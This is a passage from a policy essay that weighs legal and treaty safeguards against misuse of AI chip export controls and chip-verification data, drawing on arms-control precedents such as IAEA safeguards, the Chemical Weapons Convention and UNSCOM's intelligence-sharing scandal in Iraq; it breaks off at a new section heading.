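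It is hard to draw a fair line between proper and improper bargains over chip controls. For example, the United States could properly ease controls for a country that agreed to police smugglers. A law could allow bargains about the spread of the controlled technology and forbid all others. BIS would then have to explain each large decision in writing, based on what the buyer could do with the chips, and could not cite "national security" alone.

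In the Johor case, ECRA would stop BIS from charging the data-centre owner for its licence but would do very little about the delay. BIS must tell an applicant why it has refused a licence, but it can avoid giving a reason by leaving the application undecided. Under the section, licensing should generally take 30 days, but this is only the "sense of Congress" and is not binding. A firm deadline for BIS to decide and give its reason would protect the Malaysian company better than a more precise statement of purpose.

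### Congressional review of licences

In July, Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

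The ban is the stronger limit because officials can't sell licences they have no power to issue. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25 per cent of Blackwell sales. The ban would prevent that arrangement. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and the period ran from that day, the minimum ban period would end in June 2028. Officials could then regain their discretion over licences, and with it the temptation to sell them.

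The review is a limited check on the president. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Congress already reviews large arms sales in this way. In 2019 it voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The administration had also skipped the waiting period by declaring an emergency.

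If the chip review works like the one for arms, Congress would have learned of the H200 licences sooner, though the review would probably not have stopped them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figure of nearly 580,000 chips only in November 2026, ten months after the rule, and its Republican leaders were among those who objected. Early notice gives opponents time to press the company and the White House before the chips have left. The notice would be even more useful if it had to include any payment or trade concession that came with the licence.

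Congress could reverse the default, so that the largest licences for China took effect only if it approved them. Lawmakers could manage to vote on a handful of licences a year, though they might start asking for favours in return for their support.

Neither version helps the Johor owner, whose complaint is that BIS won't grant a licence. Both would give Congress a chance to stop BIS from granting one.

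### A ban on disabling chips

The power to switch off chips a country already has would give a negotiator more leverage than the power to withhold new ones. The Chip Security Act does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches. Congress could go further and prohibit such a requirement, with wording such as "The Secretary may not require any means of disabling an exported chip remotely."

The revenue deals suggest two ways around that sentence. The government could ask Nvidia to include the feature voluntarily in return for faster licences, just as Nvidia and AMD agreed to the 15 per cent. Or another department could make the demand, just as customs collects a charge that BIS may not collect. A tighter version would read, "No officer of the United States may require, request or accept a means of disabling an exported chip remotely, or use one." It would need an exception for government-owned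 chips, and it should let private owners lock their own machines against thieves.

Such a ban would rule out a remote shutdown even when it might be the only way left to affect smuggled chips, for example if smugglers moved 512 chips from Johor to Shenzhen. Congress could allow a shutdown in such cases with a court order that named the chips and found that somebody had diverted them. A judge could approve that order for the 512 smuggled chips but not for every chip in Malaysia, so the power would be useless as a threat in trade talks. Every chip would still need the shutdown feature, though, so Nvidia's objection that hackers could exploit it would be as strong as before.

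Either version needs someone who can enforce it. A data centre whose chips are shut off is in a much better position to sue than the rivals on Dong's list, because no court would doubt its injury. Congress would have to give owners, wherever they are based, a right to sue and exempt those suits from section 1762. A secret switch that nobody has used is harder to challenge, because no owner could prove that it had injured them. For that, independent engineers would have to inspect the chip's design before export and be required to report their findings to Congress.

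## Treaty clauses that confine verification data to verification

Congress could repeal any of the American limits described so far, and Malaysia would have no say. A treaty could bind Malaysia, the United States and China at once, and none of them could rewrite it alone. But a treaty also gives more governments, some of them rivals, access to the data.

Drafters of arms-control agreements have dealt with this problem since the 1950s. Some agreements leave verification to the members themselves, while others set up an inspectorate, an international body that collects and assesses data to verify that members comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its agreement with each state is usually based on a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Many states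 have added a protocol based on a second model, INFCIRC/540 of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate called the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets members fly over each other's territory with cameras and has no inspectorate. The test-ban treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but its network of seismic and other sensors already operates.

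| | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Open Skies Treaty | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Anything the agency obtains | Mainly what a state or the Director-General marks confidential | Images and other sensor data | What members receive in confidence, and monitoring data |
| Whom the clause binds | The agency and its staff | The inspectorate, its staff and members | Members | The organisation and members |
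| What members may use it for | No rule | Their rights and duties under the convention | The treaty's purposes | Their rights and duties under the treaty |
| What members see | What the agency's Board needs | Declarations and general reports | Any images, on request | All monitoring data |
| After a breach | Procedures approved by the Board | Investigation, discipline, a disputes commission | A commission that acts by consensus | A council that acts by two-thirds majority |

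### Whom the clauses bind

Under paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns while applying the agreement. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Signed agreements follow the model closely. Article 5 of Iran's safeguards agreement, for instance, contains the same ban.

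These duties bind only the agency, not the governments that receive its information. If one of the 35 governments on the Board passed a report about a foreign plant to its own trade ministry, it would not break paragraph 5. States accept safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material stays out of weapons, but that phrase limits the inspectors' task, and a government could argue that it does not cover what happens to a report afterwards.

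Article 15 of INFCIRC/540 strengthens protection within the IAEA by requiring a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include rules on handling information, staff contracts and breaches, and the Board must approve and periodically review it. Inspectors' wider access made this necessary. The IAEA was updating its secrecy rules because some of the new measures were potentially sensitive, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Article 15 still doesn't limit what member states do with the information.

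The Chemical Weapons Convention closes that gap. Article VII requires each member to treat information it receives in confidence from the organisation as confidential, and to use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. Article II of the test-ban treaty has almost the same sentence (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). These clauses limit governments' use only of data that comes from the organisation. They don't restrict how a government uses the data it collects from its own companies to prepare its declarations.

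### What data they cover, and for what uses

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, data is confidential if the state that supplied it marks it as confidential, or if the Director-General thinks its disclosure could cause damage. Later OPCW guidance (2008) adds a further factor, whether disclosure would give somebody a selective advantage. This factor suits chips well, because the owner of the hypothetical Johor data centre might struggle to show that a leaked tenant list had damaged it, but a rival cloud company in Singapore would plainly gain from the list.

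The annex also limits what inspectors collect. They may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only relevant facts. Sensitive documents can stay locked up at the plant. Under this rule, an inspector in Johor who noticed a bank's name on a rack while reading serial numbers could not write it down.

A clause that limits data to a treaty's purposes is only as narrow as those purposes. The Open Skies Treaty (reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) requires members to use images "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Its preamble includes openness, the monitoring of arms agreements, and crisis management among those purposes. Most uses a defence ministry might have for a photograph of a foreign airbase fit at least one of them.

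The treaty therefore relies more on limiting what the cameras can see. They may not pick out anything smaller than about 30 centimetres, and members have the right to help certify each sensor. In 2016 Russia asked to use digital sensors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), some people objected that Russia would gather more precise intelligence, while others replied that every member could buy the same images. Both sides assumed that members used the images for intelligence.

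### What members see

The test-ban treaty gives every member equal access to all the monitoring data, both raw and processed. The organisation must store everything, with no date for deletion. This openness makes sense for seismic data, which shows explosions and earthquakes without revealing anyone's customers. It also lets a small country without its own sensors judge whether a neighbour has tested a bomb. The treaty expressly leaves scientific exchange of data unrestricted, and tsunami warning centres already receive some of the monitoring data.

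Chemical inspections reveal much more about companies, so members of the Chemical Weapons Convention receive less data. They routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on the results of verification. The inspectorate may make an inspection report less sensitive before sending it out. Under the Open Skies Treaty, a member that asks for copies of images must notify the country photographed, so that country always knows who requested them. The other treaties could usefully copy this rule.

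### After a breach

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure for dealing with a leak. The Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a leak or a member alleges one. Staff who broke the rules face discipline, and in serious cases the Director-General may waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. Members get 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about their territory.

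The length of the staff's duty of confidentiality is less clear. The annex forbids staff to disclose confidential information even after they leave and sets no end date, but the secrecy agreement each of them signs expires five years after they leave. A chip treaty could avoid this discrepancy by making both duties last the same length of time.

These measures work against employees, but the Director-General cannot discipline a member state. The organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. The convention's disputes commission hears cases that involve both a member and the organisation, so if one government misused data that the inspectorate had lawfully sent it, the victim would probably have to use the convention's general procedure for disputes between members.

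The other treaties are weaker still. Under the test-ban treaty, the 51-member Executive Council may consider an abuse of members' rights, but it needs 34 votes to act. The Open Skies commission decides by consensus, so a government accused of misuse could block any finding against it. The treaty does require members to pay compensation for damage they cause while carrying it out, but its drafters were presumably thinking of plane crashes, and a government would argue that misusing a photograph isn't carrying out the treaty.

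Open Skies also shows the need to plan for members that leave. GKToday's *Treaty on Open Skies* reports that the United States withdrew in November 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, citing concerns about data handling among its reasons. The treaty requires six months' notice and a conference before a member leaves, but its withdrawal article has no rule about the images the member already has.

### Facts that a state can learn for itself

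A confidentiality clause governs only data that comes through the treaty. Members keep their national technical means, such as spy satellites, for monitoring each other. Under the test-ban treaty, no member is "precluded from using information obtained by national technical means" as long as the use is consistent with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. The treaty also forbids members from interfering with each other's lawful use of those tools.

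States have good reasons to keep their own intelligence tools, because an inspectorate may miss something and a great power is unlikely to stake its security on somebody else's report. But national intelligence isn't enough on its own. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the nuclear regime had assumed intelligence agencies would reliably find and report secret facilities, and that they failed to do so in Iraq. A treaty therefore usually relies on both inspections and national intelligence, which makes its confidentiality clause harder to enforce in two ways.

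The first problem is that misuse of the data is hard to prove. Suppose Malaysia complains that an American agency used treaty data to find out how many chips are in Johor. The agency can reply that it counted the cooling units in a satellite picture. It won't show the picture, because that would reveal how good its satellites are, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the reply is true.

The second is that treaty data can show a spy where to look. The 100,000-chip site in Johor is easy to find anyway, but a list of small sites would be valuable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) says that intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-class chips, but that it is uncertain whether they can locate those with 1,000. If a treaty register gave the address of a 1,000-chip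 hall in a Kuala Lumpur office block, an agency could direct its hackers there. The agency would get only the address from the treaty and everything else from its own tools. The test-ban treaty's wording arguably forbids using the address this way, but Malaysia would find it almost impossible to prove that the agency had done so.

### Laws that reopen what a treaty closes

Most treaties need an implementing law, a domestic statute that a state passes to carry them out. The United States passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. Its confidentiality section, 22 U.S.C. § 6744, exempts companies' business secrets from public records requests. But it requires the government to disclose the same information to other federal agencies "for enforcement of this chapter or any other law".

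The last four words could cover tax, customs, environmental or immigration law. If a chemical company declared that it had processed 40 tonnes of a listed substance, as the convention requires, but had told the tax service 25 tonnes, the section would let the tax service have the declaration. The wording is also mandatory, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of confidential business information* confirms that the government "must" disclose. BIS, which also administers chip controls, applies these rules to industry.

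The same data gets more protection abroad than in the United States. American policy is to mark all facility information that the government sends to the OPCW as "protected", the middle of three levels, which requires the OPCW's inspectorate to restrict access to it. Within the US government, any federal agency can obtain the same declaration by citing a law that it enforces.

This does not necessarily violate the convention, because Article VII limits only what a member receives from the organisation, and the American company gave its declaration to its own government. A conflict could arise over data about foreign plants, which the United States receives from the organisation. Section 6744 covers information acquired "under the Convention", but it protects business secrets as defined in another section, and Congress wrote that definition mainly with American companies in mind. If the statute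 and the convention did conflict, American courts would try to reconcile them and, if they could not, would generally apply the statute because it is more recent. The United States would then be in breach of the convention even though its officials were following American law.

The statute improves on the rule for export licences by usually requiring the government to give a company 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects, before publishing the company's secrets in the national interest. But the government need not give notice when it sends the information to another agency for law enforcement. Officials who knowingly make a forbidden disclosure face up to five years in prison.

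### What proposals for AI agreements provide

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants states to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft is a useful test because it contains full treaty articles. It would require every member to register each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and to update the register at least every 90 days. The register would include locations, quantities, serial numbers and connections between chips. Operators might also have to declare what their chips are computing, and inspectors could rerun the work to check.

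The draft requires the technical body that runs the agreement to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. Inspectors may pass on only pertinent information, and they may not take storage devices or data out of a facility where they approve a training run. The body reviews training code and data under supervision, with logs of who had access.

Another paragraph undoes much of this for the two most powerful members, the United States and China. The technical body must give them "all information it receives or generates" and may not filter or withhold anything. The draft's commentary cites paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 as a precedent for protecting secrets, but it quotes only the duty to take precautions and omits the next sentence, which forbids the IAEA from sharing what it learns with any state.

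Scher and colleagues leave the flow of data unfiltered because they expect that neither Washington nor Beijing would trust an agreement it could not check with its own analysts, and that either might suspect a technical body that held something back. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the lack of a limit on use. The test-ban treaty also gives members all its monitoring data, and it still restricts what they may use it for. None of the draft's first thirteen articles has a similar restriction, so China's government could receive a declaration of what a bank was computing in Johor and pass it to a Chinese competitor.

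The draft does limit the purpose of force. It allows members to sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort to prevent superintelligence, but not as a pretext for seizing territory or resources. A similar limit would work for data, but those listed in the register would still be at risk, because members would be allowed to use the register to choose targets for a permitted strike.

The draft also defines national technical means to include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, and forbids members to interfere with them. If a Malaysian agency helped the Johor operator block an American intrusion, the United States might accuse Malaysia of interference. Malaysia could reply that the draft protects only lawful methods, but states disagree about when hacking for intelligence violates international law. A chip treaty should state that ordinary security measures such as encryption don't count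 as interference.

In a 2025 Oxford report on verification, Ben Harack and colleagues look instead for ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. Inspectors would then learn less that a treaty has to protect, but it would still need a clause limiting the use of data on where the chips are and who owns them.

### How much evidence members need

Strict secrecy can make a treaty hard to enforce. Suppose the inspectorate announces that 512 chips have left Johor for China, and China denies it. Other governments would struggle to impose sanctions, and to justify the cost to their own companies, with only the inspectorate's word as evidence. Secrecy can also hide the inspectorate's mistakes, and a guilty government can delay an investigation by claiming that every document is a trade secret.

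A rule that withholds verification data from all members equally hurts small countries most. The United States and China have satellites and hackers to fill in what a confidential report leaves out, and Fiji does not, so the rule increases the advantage of the strongest members.

Supporters of secrecy can answer that members need evidence only about the suspected breach. To judge the Johor case, they need the serial numbers of the 512 chips, the time of each chip's last good reply, and the shipping records, but not data about the other 99,488 chips or the names of tenants who had no part in the removal. Experts from several countries could examine the original records on site and report whether the inspectorate's summary was fair.

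Secrecy also encourages honest declarations. A government that expects a rival to use its register to choose targets has a reason to leave sites off it, which gives inspectors less to check. This argument for secrecy no longer holds once there is good evidence of cheating, so the clause should then provide for more disclosure, which the accused state should not be able to veto. The chemical weapons annex allows the release of any information if the state concerned consents. That rule suits routine data, but it would not work as the only way to release evidence against that state.

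A narrow clause could also stop inspectors from adapting. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends starting with an incomplete system that members can improve as opportunities arise, which requires flexible authority. If a clause allowed data to be used only "to locate chips", members could not later use the same data to check how large a training run had been. A clause that allowed data to be used to check compliance with the treaty's obligations would avoid this problem, because the permitted uses would expand if members agreed to new obligations, but not otherwise.

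### A clause for chip verification data

> (1) "Verification data" means everything anyone obtains through a check this treaty requires, and everything worked out from it.
>
> (2) The inspectorate, its staff and all members may use verification data only to judge compliance with this treaty and to respond to a breach, including by prosecuting whoever caused it.
>
> (3) Every member receives the same result for each site: passed, failed or unresolved. If a site fails, or stays unresolved for 30 days, every member also receives the facts needed to judge that case, even without the host state's consent.
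>
> (4) Each member shall prohibit its agencies and companies by law from using verification data for any other purpose. It receives no data until that law is in force.
>
> (5) Members may monitor compliance by their own technical means, but may not break into systems that carry or store verification data.
>
> (6) A member or an affected company may complain of misuse to an independent panel. The panel may inspect any recipient's access logs, suspend its access and award compensation.
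>
> (7) These duties continue after a member leaves the treaty.

Paragraph (4) responds to section 6744. The paragraph would require the United States and Malaysia to change their laws before they saw any verification data, when they would have the most reason to do so. Intelligence agencies would resist letting their logs be inspected under paragraph (6), so negotiators might have to settle for a panel whose members hold security clearances from several countries.

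Suppose the treaty's members include Malaysia, where the data centre is, the United States, where Nvidia designed the chips, and China, the United States' rival. In an ordinary month, the Johor site passes inspection, and the inspectorate tells the three governments only that it passed. An American trade negotiator could not learn from this how many chips Malaysia has. If the treaty capped the number of chips in each country, however, members would need the totals, and no clause could stop a negotiator who had seen them from bearing them in mind. The panel could act only on provable misuse, such as a briefing paper that cited the register.

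The American intelligence agency would gain nothing from the treaty either, but it might not need to, because BIS can already get the tenant list with the owner's licence application. That application is not a check under the treaty, so the clause would not cover it. China has no comparable file on Johor and could reasonably complain that the clause favours the chips' home state. The United States would be unlikely to put its licensing files under international control. It could offer to limit their use by domestic law, but China would have to decide how much to trust Congress to keep those limits.

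The treaty would help most against the Malaysian tax authority, which no American statute can bind. Malaysian officials would probably accompany the inspectors and see more than anyone else, and paragraph (4) would stop them from passing their notes to the tax authority. The tax authority could still demand the operator's invoices and electricity bills under its ordinary powers.

The clause works least well when a check fails. If 512 chips disappear and the evidence points to Shenzhen, paragraph (3) entitles China to the same facts as everyone else, including the serial numbers. A Chinese official could warn the smugglers, who would know which chips to hide. Withholding the facts from China alone would give it a reason to reject the finding. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by treating the site as unresolved for the first 30 days, which would give Malaysian police time to seize shipping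 records and question the staff before China received the serial numbers.

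## How inspection data has been used in arms control

Inspectors have handled secret data for decades under weaker rules than the clause above. Iraq in the 1990s is the best-documented case of reuse of inspection data, because American officials later confirmed part of what Iraq had alleged.

### Why the inspectors in Iraq needed spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until mid-1997, when Richard Butler of Australia took over. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until it had disarmed.

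Governments lent UNSCOM much of its staff. In *Shifting Priorities* (Scoblic and Rice, 2000), Ekéus stressed that these staff had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reports that each inspector had to sign a pledge never to reveal data to their government or the public. The pledge did not bind the governments that had lent the inspectors and to which they would later return.

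Butler did not expect the pledge to hold after people went home. In *richard butler*, a 1999 Frontline interview, he said that returning experts would "of course" have briefed their governments. He went further in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic 1999), saying he knew that members of his staff were leaking assessments to their governments while they worked for him, and that he did not mean Americans. He named nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim, but the head of an inspectorate has little reason to invent leaks by his own staff.

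UNSCOM also depended on intelligence agencies for leads. According to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors had always owed their success to information such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, and about 40 countries gave various kinds of help.

The need grew in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons programmes. The units that moved the weapons also guarded Saddam, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Information that helped inspectors find the weapons could therefore also help someone locate Saddam. Ekéus says he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997 (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*).

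### How the eavesdropping worked

Three arrangements for intercepting Iraqi communications later came to light:

1. **Portable scanners, 1996–97.** Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners and recorders that anyone could buy in a shop. Ekéus approved their use. Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq and delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.
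2. **Automatic devices, from March 1998.** The United States took over. American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as UNSCOM staff and hid devices that sent intercepted signals by satellite to the NSA. Only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results.
3. **Antennas in the camera system, from 1996.** UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites that sent pictures to its Baghdad office. American technicians who installed the transmission equipment hid antennas in it to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains that this operation, unlike the others, reportedly went on without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons.

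The scanners were of limited use to inspectors in the field. They picked up warnings to weapons sites that a team was on its way, but analysts abroad had to decode and translate the recordings first, so the warnings never reached the team in time. UNSCOM did learn from the recordings how Iraq hid things. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) reports that the British analysts tired of the work because 99 per cent of the conversations were useless.

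The 1998 takeover made reuse much easier. While inspectors carried the recorders, UNSCOM at least knew what it had collected. Afterwards, the NSA held all the raw material and decided what was relevant to disarmament. Israeli analysts had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw material at NSA headquarters.

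American officials said the change protected inspectors, whose lives would have been in danger if Iraqis had caught them with the scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get sole control. Both may be true, since the portable equipment was dangerous to carry, but removing it didn't require cutting UNSCOM off from the full transcripts.

### What the participants said

The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* broke the story on 6 January 1999. American officials at first described any intelligence they had received as a by-product of the inspectors' mission (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). By 8 January they had confirmed to Lippman and Gellman that the United States ran the interceptions and kept material that UNSCOM did not need, including some that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. They said this last material had been of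 little use for that purpose, and they blamed Iraq for having the same people guard its weapons and its president.

The report on the camera system followed on 2 March. A White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, and that no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had been used for regime change. He would not discuss whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. The evidence for it therefore comes from unnamed officials and documents that the *Post* described, and is weaker than the evidence for the interceptions, which were confirmed.

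Ekéus, Ritter and Butler gave accounts that overlap more than their quarrels suggest.

Ekéus said in January 1999 that UN inspectors, not the United States, had run the eavesdropping. He had left before the Americans took it over, so this may well be true of his time there. In July 2002 he told Swedish Radio more bluntly that the United States and other countries had manipulated the inspections for political ends. BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002) reports him saying that the Americans had sought information on how Iraq organised its security services and on where Saddam was.

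Ritter agreed that the UN had been in charge at first. He told Lynch that his team knew a great deal about presidential security but would "dump" any information about Saddam's personal safety. Then, he said, the Americans "bullied their way in". Ritter's account is hard to assess. When he resigned in August 1998, he complained that Washington gave the inspectors too little support, but later complained that the CIA had infiltrated them. Butler flatly denied one meeting that Ritter's book describes. But American officials confirmed Ritter's central claim that the United States took control in the spring of 1998.

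Butler denied handing any function over to the Americans. He said he had approved some technical help, refused other proposals, and reduced overall use of foreign intelligence in 1998. He told Scoblic that others had credibly argued that somebody added an extra circuit to equipment lent to UNSCOM, but that he could not know what went on behind his back. This is a fair answer about the hidden antennas, but a less satisfying one about the 1998 devices, whose output went only to him and his deputy.

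The press accounts also conflict. *TIME* wrote that the devices left Iraq in the inspectors' baggage in December 1998, while Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring had continued. Vest and Madsen (1999) quote a source who would not have been surprised if Australians had done the work at American request. The outline of the affair is well established, but many details come only from anonymous briefings.

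### The bombing of December 1998

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. Their stated aims were to damage Iraq's weapons programmes and reduce its threat to its neighbours. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, the defence analyst William Arkin (1999) found that only 13 of the 100 listed targets were chemical, biological or missile facilities. Another 35 belonged to the air defences and three were army bases in the south. The other 49 were parts of the regime itself, including palaces, the secret police and the barracks of individual guard battalions.

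Arkin, who had been in contact with almost a dozen officers and analysts, wrote that UNSCOM's folders on buildings it wanted to inspect became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. The United States had hit only two sites connected with protecting Saddam in the 1991 war, but such sites made up a fifth of the target list in 1998.

That April, Seymour Hersh wrote in the *New Yorker* that American technicians had used the intercepts to find a pattern in Saddam's movements that might allow an attempt to kill him. Hamre reproduces the passage.

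Butler strongly doubted the link to the bombing. He told Frontline that the Pentagon would not rely on any one source for something as serious as targeting. That is a good argument against the idea that UNSCOM supplied the whole target list, but not against the idea that it supplied part of it. American officials conceded to *TIME* that the devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, and said the information had helped "only moderately". Inspection data very probably fed the list, but it is unknown how many of the 49 regime targets would have been on it anyway.

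A rule limiting inspection data to disarmament might not have ruled out using it to choose bombing targets. One target was the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, who ran Saddam's personal security and also, according to Lynch, the system for hiding weapons. A government bound by such a rule could have argued that bombing his home served disarmament. It would have had more trouble justifying the use of UNSCOM data against Baath party headquarters.

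### What the affair cost

Iraq stopped the weapons inspections in August 1998 and the monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the bombing. The spying reports did not cause their departure, but made it much harder for them to return. Crossette (1999) reported that some officials and diplomats at the UN thought the inspection system was increasingly unlikely to survive, and worried about the UN's other disarmament work. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* records that Butler announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term. No UN inspectors searched for chemical or biological weapons in Iraq for almost four years.

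Iraq's accusations were partly true and partly a pretext. In October 1997, about fifteen months before the newspaper reports, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz complained to the UN that the United States was trying to topple Iraq's government and that this had skewed UNSCOM's composition. But Iraq had lied about its biological weapons until 1995, and it would have wanted fewer inspections whoever ran them.

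### The successor

The Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to get inspectors back. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever it could and rely less on staff whom governments supplied free of charge. The letter said that the UN's relationship with intelligence providers "should be one-way only", apart from dialogue to clarify a tip, and that inspectors should not serve any purpose outside the Council's resolutions.

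The Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999. Ekéus thought it was formally no different from UNSCOM, since both had UN contracts and were funded by Iraqi oil. But Hans Blix, the former IAEA head who ran UNMOVIC, changed how inspections worked in practice. UNSCOM teams had passed through an American base in Bahrain for briefing and debriefing, and Blix moved the transit point to Cyprus. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite pictures, which had not been an option in the 1990s, so it depended less on what governments chose to show it.

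The one-way rule was not absolute. Blix has acknowledged that inspectors probably told an agency whether its tip had led to anything. If an agency suggests a building and hears that it was empty, the agency has in effect used the inspectors to search it. But if inspectors never report back, they will get worse tips, because the agency can't learn which of its sources are wrong.

Strict rules might also have cut off the supply of intelligence. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) quotes Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, as saying that sharing secret information with all member states "won't work". UNMOVIC still received tips. It visited roughly 30 of the suggested sites and found no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons at any of them because, as it turned out, Iraq no longer had any.

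No comparable scandal over UNMOVIC has emerged. This is some evidence that the redesign worked, but not much, because inspections lasted only 111 days, from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, before the United States and Britain invaded. Independent staff also can't stop outsiders from stealing information. In 2004 Australia's public broadcaster reported that intelligence agencies had listened to Blix's mobile phone while he was in Iraq. Blix had suspected surveillance but had no proof.

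### Iran and the IAEA

Iran has long accused the IAEA of leaking information. In September 2012 its nuclear chief, Fereydoon Abbasi, told the agency's annual conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. His evidence was the timing of an inspection request. Explosions cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and inspectors asked for an unannounced visit early the next morning.

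The accusation became much more serious on 12 June 2025, when Iranian state media cited documents that Iran said it had taken from Israel. The reports claimed the documents showed that the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed more than ten nuclear scientists, including Abbasi. On 22 June, the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow.

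The IAEA denies that it is biased or works for Israel. Its head, Rafael Grossi, also argued that its reports gave no grounds for an attack, since the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

No independent body is known to have authenticated Iran's documents, and Israel had other ways to learn the names. A UN sanctions list named Abbasi and another leading scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2007. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive on Iran's past nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. The agency may still have passed on names, but the killings are poor evidence that it did.

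There is much stronger evidence for two other breaches. First, the IAEA sends its quarterly reports on Iran to governments on restricted terms, but someone leaks them, and news agencies often quote them the same day. The source could easily be a government, since so many delegations hold copies. Second, the agency reported in May 2025 conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents, which would have helped it prepare for inspectors' questions.

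On 2 July 2025, Iran's president brought into force a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the remaining inspectors left two days later. The law made their return depend on, among other things, the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how to resume inspections. After earlier UN sanctions came back into force later that month, Iran said the agreement no longer applied. It formally ended the agreement on 20 November, when the IAEA's Board demanded information about the bombed sites. By then the agency had been unable for five months to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

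Iran plainly gains from hiding that uranium, so its complaints about leaks may be a pretext. But it has reason to worry even without leaks because, as with UNSCOM, the information inspectors need would also help an attacker. If inspectors found the uranium in a particular tunnel, the agency could lawfully tell its Board, which includes the United States, and the United States had just bombed Iran.

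### Leaks and break-ins at the chemical inspectorate

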